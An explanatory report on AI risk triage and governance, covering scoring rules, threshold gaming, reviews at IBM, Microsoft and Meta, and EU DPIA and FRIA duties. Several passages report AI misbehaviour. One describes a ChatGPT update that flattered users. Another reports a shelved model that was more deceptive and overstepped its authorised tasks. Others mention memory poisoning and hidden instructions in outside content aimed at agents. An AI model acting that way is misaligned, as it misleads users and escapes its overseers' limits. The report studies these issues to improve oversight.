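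Whether to use the highest score or the average also depends on how much harm each score represents. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. If each step on the bank's scale meant ten times as much expected harm, a score of 9 would represent 100 million times the harm of a score of 1. Almost all of the total expected harm would then come from security, so the highest score would summarize the total well, while the average would greatly understate it.

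*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) has an example of how much the rule matters. It compares verdicts on six invented projects. The riskiest had a risk score of 25, and the next riskiest had 15. An existing scoring method, as implemented, gave the riskiest project a conditional go-ahead because its composite score was acceptable. Under the "or" rule in the method's documentation, the verdict was "no go".

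Liu and colleagues use the highest score to prevent this. They rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its power to act, the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier. The framework also averages the scores, which is intended to help separate low from medium risk, but under the published rules the average never changes the result. This is because any score of 2 already makes an agent at least medium risk, and an agent with only 1s always averages 1.

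A highest-score rule flags too many systems. In this framework, an AI system that faces the public, handles regulated data or connects to a third party's systems gets a 3, and a bank has many such systems. If each of the twelve dimensions independently had a 10% chance of a 3, about 72% of systems would land in the top tier. Real scores are correlated, so the true share would probably be lower, but it could still be more than the specialists can handle. One solution is to send a system with a high score in only one domain to that domain's specialist and reserve the full joint review for systems with high scores in several domains.

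### Canada's scoring rules put to the test

Canada's questionnaire adds up points, which hides an isolated severe risk much as an average does. The six risk areas are worth up to 169 points: 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm, 8 for the type of decision, 52 for the decision's impact and 55 for the data. The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% or more.

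Some extreme cases show how far one area can move the result:

| Answers | Points | Share of maximum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for impact, zero elsewhere | 52 | 31% | II (moderate) |
| Maximum for data, zero elsewhere | 55 | 33% | II (moderate) |
| Maximum for impact and data, zero elsewhere | 107 | 63% | III (high) |
| Maximum everywhere except data, which scores zero | 114 | 67% | III (high) |

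The impact questions cover rights, health, economic interests and whether the effects are reversible. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them would get only a "moderate" rating if it scored zero on the other questions, so severe effects on people cannot produce a high rating on their own. A highest-score rule would put the same system at Level IV. Real systems are unlikely to have such extreme scores.

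Mitigation can then lower the score. The 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, and a team that earns at least 80% of them, which takes 62 points, has 15% deducted from its risk score. For example, a system with 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, is at Level III and stays there if the team earns 61 mitigation points. One more point lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, and moves it to Level II, which can change the safeguards the department must adopt.

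The deduction applies to the whole score, whether or not the mitigation addresses the system's main risk. For example, points for a good audit trail could help to lower the rating of a system whose main danger is an irreversible decision. The questions on risk reduction alone carry up to 67 points, so a team could earn the deduction without a single point for consultation. On the other hand, 15% is a modest limit. Murphy and Matthews suggest a formula that gives mitigation far more weight:

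*risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)*

Ratings for likelihood, impact and controls all run from 1 to 5. A hazard with likelihood 4 and impact 5 scores 20 before controls. If the team rates its controls at 4, the score falls to 4, and a rating of 5 lowers it to zero. Anyone using this formula for triage would want someone outside the project to rate the controls.

Another weakness of the Canadian instructions is that a team must select the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a team that knows little about its system can end up with a lower rating than one that has investigated it properly. It would be better to treat an unknown answer about a serious risk as a reason to call in a specialist.

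Even at the lowest level, a Canadian department must consult its legal services, monitor results and provide a way to challenge decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also recommends completing the questionnaire with a multidisciplinary team, and privacy officials must review it before publication. So the questionnaire coordinates specialist reviews more than it replaces them. A company that copied the scoring but dropped these requirements would have a much weaker system.

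### Teams that rate their own systems

The people who complete the form usually want to launch the product. Murphy and Matthews argue that a high rating can bring delay and extra cost, which gives teams an incentive, on top of ordinary optimism, to describe risks as manageable. They propose replacing guesses with facts that someone else can check. The bank's team would record whether anyone had tested for bias, how varied the customers are and how many complaints there have been, rather than estimate the likelihood of unfair refusals. Murphy and Matthews list 64 such factors but have not yet tested whether using them improves assessments.

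Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* illustrates the problem. It assesses a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits by whether the payment is likely to change, so that officers can close the cases where it is not. The department says the worst case is that the model classes someone entitled to more money as "no change", but its team rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". The team justified its ratings for the duration of the effects, for rights and for equality with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog. It also reported that the system connects to other IT systems, but earned a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no such connections.

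The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I, for which the form listed no peer review or special approval to operate. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 points. If the team used that scale, three more points would have put the system at Level II. This doesn't prove the system was dangerous, and staff randomly checked the claims it had marked as unchanged. But a reviewer from outside the team would probably have challenged several answers.

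The assessment of Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications raises similar doubts. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, found that it rated the system Level II overall but rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The immigration department reasoned that the system could approve eligibility but never refuse an application. Applicants on Reddit described long waits that disrupted job offers and family visits. These posts are not a representative sample and cannot show that the system caused the delays, but they point to harm from delay, which the department's reasoning did not address. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written explanation, so readers have little information for checking a rating that looks wrong.

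In threshold gaming, a more deliberate form of the same problem, a team chooses its answers so that the score falls just below a limit. An older version of the Government of Canada's online questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displays the score and level on the page. Teams can repeat it as often as they like, and the government doesn't store their answers. This helps a team learn early which features would raise its rating, so it can change them. But it also lets a team change an answer instead of the system, and nobody else would see the earlier attempt.

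The bank could keep every version of the form and have someone outside the project check any score close to a limit. It could also look for an unusual cluster of scores just below each limit. Canadian departments must publish their final assessments, so outside researchers could look for the same pattern in those scores.

### Tiers that go out of date

A tier that was correct at launch can become wrong when the system changes. The bank might launch its agent with a low rating to answer questions about opening hours, then give it access to refunds six months later. If nobody reassesses the agent, it keeps its low rating even though it now moves money. CSIRO lists this among the drawbacks of current practice, noting that organisations often assess AI risk once and never make the assessment part of ongoing risk management.

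A new edition of the form can make an old tier hard to interpret, even if the system hasn't changed. Another published set of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a very similar benefits project. Its risk score is lower than the first project's (27 versus 30), but its level is higher (II versus I), most likely because the teams used editions with different maximum scores. A company that revises its questionnaire should therefore rescore the systems it has already approved, starting with those close to a tier threshold.

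Incidents can reopen a case only if someone notices them. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) analyzed 480 AI incidents and found that only 24 were internally monitored. It proposes tying the frequency of review to the tier, with continuous monitoring and quarterly outside audits for the most critical systems. This helps with systems that the triage rated correctly, but a dangerous system with a low rating would get the lightest monitoring. Technical triggers would be more reliable. For example, the bank could configure its systems to block new payment permissions for an agent until the case has reopened.

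Random audits of the low tiers are the main way to discover what the triage misses. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a system for medical insurance appeals that sends clear cases to a queue from which reviewers sample 10%. In the example with 2,000 launches, triage lets 1,725 through, 15 of them hazardous. A 10% sample means about 173 extra in-depth reviews, which would find 1.35 hazards on average and none in roughly one year out of four. The company has only 25 reviews to spare. A random audit is an inefficient way to catch individual hazards, but it is worthwhile because each hazard it finds can be traced to a question that someone answered wrongly or that the form lacked, and because results from several years give a rough estimate of the triage's detection rate.

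A specialist override takes less work. It lets any specialist pull a case into full review, whatever its score and without the product team's consent. Suppose the specialists read a short description of each of the 1,725 launches and use their 25 spare reviews on the ones that worry them. If five of those 25 are hazardous, the specialists would find 4.5 more hazards on average, compared with about 0.2 from 25 random picks. But they would rely on the product teams' own descriptions, so an override is little help when a description leaves out the dangerous feature. Only the random audit gives those launches the same chance of review as any other.

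## How have companies and public bodies combined their reviews?

A specialist override works only if the specialist can hold up a launch. At the bank, the security reviewer would achieve little by reopening the agent's case if the product manager released the agent anyway. IBM, Microsoft and Meta have linked their reviews more closely in recent years, but they merged different things and gave different people the power to stop a product. England's National Health Service (NHS) put several checks on suppliers' software into one form. The three companies publish far more about the speed and number of their reviews than about the problems the reviews find.

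### Shared processes, separate specialists

IBM's combined programme grew out of its privacy work. Brown's *Four strategic shifts to supercharge value creation with your AI governance program* traces it to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gave the company a fixed deadline and many unfamiliar duties. In 2022 IBM's privacy office launched a system for managing privacy and machine-learning models. According to IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance*, other parts of its AI governance, such as the ethics board, still ran in parallel with that system.

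IBM then built the Integrated Governance Program, which handles compliance for data, privacy and AI together. The privacy office designed it with the Chief Data Office, the regulatory lawyers and the ethics board, and they merged much of the process. Requests to use data now go through a single intake, and developers can search a catalogue of data sets and models that IBM has already cleared for possible reuse. Brown's list of the groups that built the programme does not include a security team, so the programme is narrower than a merger of all four reviews.

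According to IBM's (2024) report on its ethics board's first five years, each business unit has AI Ethics Focal Points, employees who are the first contact for ethical concerns. For a proposed AI use, they look at the type of data behind the system, who will use it and where, and whether a secondary use could cause harm. They can reduce a project's risks on their own or forward the project to the AI Ethics Board, which IBM founded in 2019 and now calls the Responsible Technology Board. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board.

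If the bank worked this way, someone in the customer-service division would examine the refund agent first. That person would know how staff handle refunds and might spot a problem that a distant committee would miss. But they would also work for the division that wanted to launch the agent, and the board could not review a case that nobody forwarded. IBM doesn't report how many cases the Focal Points settled or passed on, so we can't tell how selective this first stage is.

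Microsoft coordinates its reviews through a shared intake form, but its security and privacy specialists keep their own roles. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes a single portal for the company's internal AI projects. A team registers its system during the design phase, and certain answers, such as a plan to publish the tool outside the company, trigger extra requirements. Before launch, the team documents the data it will use, the possible harms and its safeguards. Experts from the Office of Responsible AI, Security, Privacy and other teams then review projects that involve generative AI or a sensitive use. The office works with privacy, security, digital safety and accessibility as separate fields.

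Microsoft rewrote its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, in the year to June 2026. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the new version has core requirements for every AI model, platform or application, plus extra ones for particular situations such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. A new chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft buys from other companies and deploys. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams, including security, helped write the new version. Its modular design should make it easier to change the rules for agents without revising the rest.

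Microsoft comes closest to joint analysis in its threat modelling for agents. The company built the same new techniques into its Responsible AI Standard and its Security Development Lifecycle, the long-standing process its engineers follow to build secure software. The techniques cover the misuse of tools, agents that gain permissions they should not have, interference between agents, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that a system later relies on. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the subject. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) connects this work to a broader move from examining single models to examining how models, tools, data and people interact.

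At the bank, the security and ethics reviewers could both use one such analysis. Microsoft also keeps a common catalogue of dozens of security, privacy and psychological risks, and coordinates it with the scale it uses to rate reported flaws. The catalogue should help Microsoft's teams recognise when they are discussing the same problem, although each team still does its own review.

The NHS in England went further in combining its forms. Its Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, introduced in 2021, apply to digital health products, including those that use AI. The form covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability (whether the product can exchange data with other systems), and usability and accessibility. Originally, a product had to pass the first four sections, and the fifth was scored separately. Excellent data protection therefore could not make up for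 a missing clinical safety case, although it might under a points total like the Canadian government's.

Much of the evidence for the form comes from separate specialist work. The supplier provides a log of clinical hazards, a DPIA and the results of a penetration test, in which security testers try to break into the product. The NHS organisation buying the product then assesses this evidence. The form saves suppliers from answering a different questionnaire for every hospital, but the buyer still needs people who can recognise a weak hazard log or a superficial penetration test. Fairness between groups of patients is not one of the form's five headings, so a buyer that relied on the form alone could overlook it.

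### How Meta moved from human approval to automated review

Allyn and Bond (2025) report in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that Meta's product updates used to need approval from risk assessors, almost all of them human, before reaching billions of users. The assessors carried out privacy reviews and "integrity" reviews, which covered issues such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods.

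The privacy review had legal backing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with the company, then called Facebook, in 2012, and alleged in 2019 that it had broken the settlement. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accepted a stricter order. Hunton's *FTC Announces Record Breaking Facebook Settlement Order* explains that the company must assess and record the effect on privacy before it launches or changes a product, service or practice. If a change poses a material risk, the company must also produce a written report, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Facebook Settlement*.

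The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) also requires the company to record known safeguards it decided not to adopt and why. Few internal reviews produce a record this useful. At the bank, it would show that the security team had asked for a lower refund limit and that managers had refused.

The order gives much less support to Meta's other reviews. It requires the company to protect the "integrity" of users' information, but this means preventing unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification of data, not dealing with violent posts or false news. When Meta decided to change both kinds of review, a regulator's order backed the privacy review, while the integrity review depended more on the company's own commitment and on other laws.

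In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, and in most cases an AI system would give an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. Human review would no longer be the default, but product teams could still request it for some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk. Meta's Irish headquarters would continue to make decisions about products and data in the European Union.

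Much of the appeal of automated review comes from Meta's workload. Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If 90% of them got an automated decision, people would still have about 180 to examine. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated work and that a company could not move quickly without automation, though she wanted human checks on the system.

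Meta defended the plan by saying that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* adds that the company had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme. However, the documents Allyn and Bond saw showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and integrity. These areas could still contain many low-risk decisions, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict, though much depends on who decides that a project is low-risk.

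Former staff doubted that product teams were suited to make that judgement. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and had little incentive to put privacy first, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. In its privacy update, Meta counters the point about incentives by calling privacy a core component of engineering teams' performance evaluations. That may help protect personal data, but it does not obviously give teams an incentive to prevent harm to children or the spread of falsehoods.

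The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, raised a different objection in *Does Meta Care About User Safety*. It argued that a risk assessment needs expertise from several disciplines and an understanding of who will use a product and whom it will affect. An AI system can quickly check a product against known rules, but its ability to foresee an unfamiliar harm depends on the system and the information it has about the product. Neither Meta nor its critics published a test of this ability.

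Meta cut more than 100 employees from its risk teams in October 2025. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, drawing on a New York Times report, said that AI would now review low-risk updates, with a later human audit, while people would continue to review products with high or new risks. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told employees that the change had already led to "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that Protti's quoted remarks mention automation but not AI, and suggests that the company may have hired too many people and then improved its procedures.

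People Matters reports that Meta combined its Global Security & Privacy team with its Regulatory Readiness and Data Protection Officer divisions in a new unit called Regulatory Compliance Programs. This could help staff share information about the same product. It also makes reporting lines more important, because the data protection officer's advice has to stay independent of the rest of the unit.

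In March 2026 Meta announced that it was turning its product privacy review into a single Risk Review that covers privacy, safety and security (Protti, 2026, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*). In most cases AI does the first review, and experts check its accuracy, oversee the system and focus on new or high-impact problems. The AI also fills in parts of the documentation and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code.

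If the AI misdescribes a product when it fills in the form, the privacy, safety and security reviewers may all start from the same mistake. But an automated check of the code could reveal that a product collects data its developers forgot to mention. The system would be most useful if it compared the form with the code and sent any mismatch to a person.

Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta has also argued in federal court in Washington that the court, rather than the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement behind its privacy review. The dispute matters for the merged process because outside pressure has helped keep the privacy part in place.

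### Who can hold up a release

The companies differ most in their treatment of routine cases:

| Organisation | Routine case | Case with serious or new risks |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | A Focal Point in the business unit assesses it | The ethics board can review it |
| Microsoft | The team must meet requirements that a questionnaire assigns | Specialists join the review before release |
| Meta before the 2025 changes | Human assessors must approve it | Human assessors must approve it |
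| Meta after the 2025 changes | AI makes the first decision, and people may audit it later | Human experts review it |

Meta used to hold every project until someone approved it. Now a project can go ahead without anyone outside the product team reviewing it first, if the questionnaire identifies no concerns. The later audit may find a risk the questionnaire missed, but people may already be using the product by then.

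Microsoft has more than one way to bring a risky project to its specialists. Employees answer a few factual questions, and the answers determine which requirements apply. A separate Sensitive Uses review covers systems that could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. According to Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, the company trains its staff, including salespeople, to flag such cases. Salespeople may know about uses that a product's developers don't, such as a hospital's plan to use it for patients. Microsoft's rules for deploying AI prohibit some uses altogether.

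A formal right to object does not guarantee that managers will listen. OpenAI described such a case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT's model too eager to please. The model flattered users and could also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update had done well in the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days later and called the decision to launch a mistake.

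OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. In September 2026 it shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

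In the first case, a few people were uneasy despite encouraging numbers, whereas in the second the model failed to meet a standard. Managers probably find a measured failure harder to dismiss than an impression, but the problems also differed in seriousness, and by 2026 OpenAI had an embarrassing precedent to avoid. Two decisions at one company are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. They do suggest that a merged report should give a specialist's concern its own entry and require a written answer. If the bank's testers found that the agent behaved strangely, high customer satisfaction in a trial should not cancel that finding.

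*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain why some warnings fail. It draws on interviews with 25 people responsible for AI ethics in technology companies. The interviewees struggled to get priority for ethics where work revolved around product launches, and they found it hard to express their concerns in the metrics that managers used. People who raised problems often took a personal risk. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on for information and influence. Merging teams can break up these informal relationships too, since a specialist who moves to a new unit may lose touch with the engineer who used to mention problems early.

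In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many described companies that reacted mainly to outside pressure and rewarded staff for goals other than responsible AI. Meta's privacy review fits this account, because the company greatly expanded its privacy work in 2019, the year of its FTC settlement. Without similar pressure from a regulator, an internal ethics review would probably have more trouble getting the same resources, whether it stood alone or formed part of a larger process.

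Some interview evidence is more favourable to combined review. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 technical staff from companies, governments, universities and nonprofits for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible AI Governance*. They found that algorithm review boards were among the more influential forms of internal governance. Support from leaders and links to existing regulatory processes seemed most important to the boards' success, while financial pressure was the greatest obstacle. These findings give some support to IBM's decision to build on its privacy programme.

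All three studies used small samples, and none of them compared similar organisations with merged and separate reviews.

### What the published figures measure

IBM estimates that the time needed to process a request to use data fell by 58% for data from other companies and 62% for its own. This is a benefit if reviewers still examine the data as carefully as before. But the figures do not include how many unsuitable data sets reviewers found, so readers cannot tell whether detection improved, worsened or stayed the same.

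IBM's results do not isolate the effect of merging the reviews. In early 2024, IBM began to test and introduce new standards for recording where data came from, and the gains came during the next eight months. These standards were part of the integrated programme, but a company with separate reviews could adopt them too. IBM also sells the governance software it uses in the programme and presents the results as a customer success story.

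Brown cites a finding from IBM's 2025 data breach report that appears to support AI governance more directly. Of the organisations that had suffered a breach, 63% had no AI governance programme or were still developing one. Interpreting this figure requires the same percentage for organisations without a breach. If that were also 63%, governance and breaches would not be associated. Even a large difference might arise because companies with good governance also spend more on ordinary security.

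Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026, and more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews. It has processed just over 1,900 Sensitive Uses cases since 2019, so almost a quarter came in that year. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar systems. These figures show that the process is large and that its workload follows changes in the technology, but they do not measure how many products changed because of a review.

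The company's case studies give more information about substantive effectiveness. One describes a review of MAI-Image-1, an image generator. The review found that the model might add children to a scene when the user had not asked for them, for example when the prompt was "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made its safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.

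The effect of review is harder to judge for Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers. The agent qualified for a Sensitive Uses review because of its agentic abilities, so the bank's refund agent would probably have qualified too. Microsoft's specialists identified hidden instructions in outside content as a key risk. The released agent flags suspected attacks and needs the user's permission before it sends or modifies anything. These safeguards are sensible, but Microsoft's account does not show whether the developers had planned them before the review. Microsoft also chose which cases to publish, so they cannot show how often a review changes a product.

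Microsoft's records of problems found after release could help measure detection. In 2025 the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported flaws, received more than 11,000 submissions, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. In about 40% of those cases, investigators found no vulnerability or safety harm, or could not reproduce the problem. Others were serious enough to require a fix. For example, outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the expected entry in an audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records and found no evidence of harm to customers.

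Microsoft could link each confirmed flaw to the review that the product had passed. Suppose the reviews found 80 serious flaws before release, and users or researchers later found 20 more that had been there from the start. The reviews would have caught 80 of the 100 known flaws:

*detection rate ≤ flaws found before release ÷ (flaws found before release + flaws found later)*

The result is an upper limit because some flaws may remain undiscovered. It would also need careful interpretation, since popular products attract more outside testers than obscure ones. Still, a company that calculated the rate the same way before and after a merger would learn much more from it than from the number of completed reviews.

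Protti writes that Meta's new process identifies risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but gives no figures for either claim. Meta's human auditors already check some of the decisions its AI makes. If they examined a random sample without seeing the AI's answer, Meta could publish how often they would have stopped or changed a product the AI had approved. It could report the results separately for privacy, safety and security, because a good overall result could hide a weak one for safety, especially if most sampled cases were simple privacy questions.

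## What do law and standards allow to be combined?

Legal backing helped keep Meta's privacy review in place, but the law also limits how far a company can merge its reviews. An organisation in the EU may describe an AI system once and discuss all its risks in one meeting, but it usually can't assume that meeting one legal duty also meets another. The clearest example is two similar assessments, the DPIA required by Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) required by Article 27 of the AI Act.

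### The DPIA and the FRIA compared

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing |
| Trigger | Processing likely to cause a high risk to people's rights and freedoms | First use of a high-risk system on the Act's list, except in critical infrastructure |
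| Content | Purposes and operations, necessity and proportionality, risks, planned measures | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, who it may affect, specific harms, human oversight, response to harm |
| Consultation | The data protection officer (DPO), and affected people where appropriate | No duty to consult, though the Act's preamble encourages it |
| Notification | The data protection regulator, if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority receives the results |

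Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, says the differences arise because the AI Act is a product safety regulation with an added concern for individual rights, while the GDPR directly protects rights over personal data.

The FRIA requirement covers far fewer organisations than the DPIA requirement, as the legal text in Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* shows. A supermarket that profiles millions of loyalty-card holders probably needs a DPIA but no FRIA. Few systems need an FRIA but no DPIA, because nearly every system that requires an FRIA also uses personal data in ways likely to require a DPIA.

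Where both apply, neither assessment covers everything the other requires. A DPIA has to establish that the processing is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 does not require. An FRIA has to describe who will oversee the system and how people can complain if it harms them, which Article 35 does not list. A bank could therefore write a good DPIA for a lending system and still have no plan for handling a complaint from a family wrongly refused a loan.

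The two documents also reach different readers. A DPIA normally stays inside the organisation unless the controller must consult the regulator because a high risk remains. The regulator then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more in complex cases. With narrow exceptions, a deployer must send the results of an FRIA to the market surveillance authority, even if the deployer considers the risks small.

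### What the EU lets organisations share

The AI Act originally provided that where a DPIA already met one of the FRIA's requirements, the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. It did not specify whether the deployer should write a second full document or only the missing parts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording in July 2026. Under the new Article 27(4), the deployer may cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA or include them in the FRIA. Copied sections can go out of date when someone revises the DPIA, so cross-references are probably safer for a system that changes often.

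The new rule reduces the writing required, but the FRIA is still a separate duty. The deployer can reuse what the DPIA already covers, but must add whatever is missing and still notify the authority. The rule does not let an FRIA replace a DPIA.

Article 9 requires providers, the organisations that develop a high-risk system or market it under their own name, to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. If another EU law already requires an internal risk management process, Article 9(10) allows the provider to make the AI work part of that process or combine the two procedures. Either way, the process must still meet all of Article 9's requirements, including those on foreseeable misuse, testing and the effects on vulnerable groups.

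Banks have a similar arrangement. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system can satisfy most of the AI Act's quality management duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. But Article 17(4) excludes the Article 9 risk management system from this concession. The bank may run that system through its existing procedures but can't substitute those procedures for it.

In a few cases, compliance with one law counts as compliance with another. The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk AI system that meets its essential security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers them. The AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness still apply. The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit certain AI Act duties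 for products such as medical devices where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, and the overall level of protection must not fall.

To merge two duties in these exceptions, legislators had to find an overlap in what the laws protect and then write the substitution into law. An organisation cannot merge the duties just by merging its forms.

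### Duties in force in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including the FRIA, partly because technical standards were lacking. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is legally presumed to comply.

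| Duty or permission | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DPIA | In force since 2018 |
| Ban on certain AI practices | In force since February 2025, with new bans on non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| Support for staff's AI literacy | In force, but the Omnibus removed the duty to ensure a sufficient level |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | In force since August 2026 |
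| Use of sensitive data to test for bias | Allowed under strict conditions since July 2026 |
| FRIA and other duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies some reason to launch early, although an agent whose language model changes every few months may not keep it for long.

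The official guidance on joint assessments is unfinished. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft FRIA questionnaire, which follows the order of Article 27(1) and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, and an automated tool will follow (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The Omnibus requires the template to allow cross-references to the DPIA where relevant. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025) had already explored how such a tool could work by treating both assessments as flows of information, but it used the older wording.

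The EDPB and the Commission are also preparing guidelines on how the two laws fit together. *A view from Brussels* (June 2026), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggested that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

In the meantime, a Catalan form offers one model. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the assessments in one document, with a shared description of the data, the AI system and the organisations involved. It keeps the legal tests separate, as the NHS form does with its pass marks. Users check separately whether the project needs a DPIA and whether it needs an FRIA, and the DPIA has its own section, with questions about necessity and people's data rights.

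*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert note for EU-funded researchers, includes a section on combining an FRIA with an ethics assessment. The note is not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right. The method uses no numeric scores and does not average across rights.

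### Sensitive data for bias testing

Testing for bias may require data that the GDPR protects especially strictly, such as data on ethnic origin or health. The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data. The new Article 4a extends this to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. Article 4a already applies, although the duty on providers of high-risk systems to look for bias has been postponed.

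The company may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if it cannot do so effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit reuse of the sensitive data, secure it, control and document access, and keep it from other parties. It must also record why the use was strictly necessary, and delete the data when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Article 4a does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to test for bias, and it lets them use sensitive data only to look for bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

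These rules would change the order of the bank's work. Its ethics team could first send the agent pairs of invented refund requests that differ only in whether the English is fluent or halting. If this reveals the bias, the bank doesn't need data on customers' ethnic origin. The bank would have a stronger case for using real data if it suspected that something in customers' transaction histories was causing the bias, since invented messages might not reproduce it. Even then, it would have to keep the data on ethnic origin away from the company that supplies its language model.

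The ethics team can design this test, but someone who knows data protection has to decide whether it meets the conditions, because a test can be useful for fairness and still be unlawful.

### Limits on merging the assessors

Under Article 38 of the GDPR, an organisation may not instruct its DPO on how to carry out the role, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing it. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management. The DPO also may not hold conflicting duties. In a 2023 case about the German company X-FAB Dresden, the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict can arise when a DPO's other tasks involve deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data.

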